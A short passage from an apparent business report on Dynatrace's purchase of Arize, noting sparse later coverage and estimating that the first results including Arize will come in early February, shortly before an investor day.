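Coverage later in November added little about Arize. Insider Monkey's *Dynatrace (DT) Sees Strong Customer Growth as Software Stocks Recover* (2026) drew on Tributary Capital Management's third-quarter investor letter, which covered a period before the purchase closed. Dynatrace published its last two sets of results about five weeks after each quarter ended. On that timetable, it would publish the first results that include Arize in early February, shortly before the investor day.
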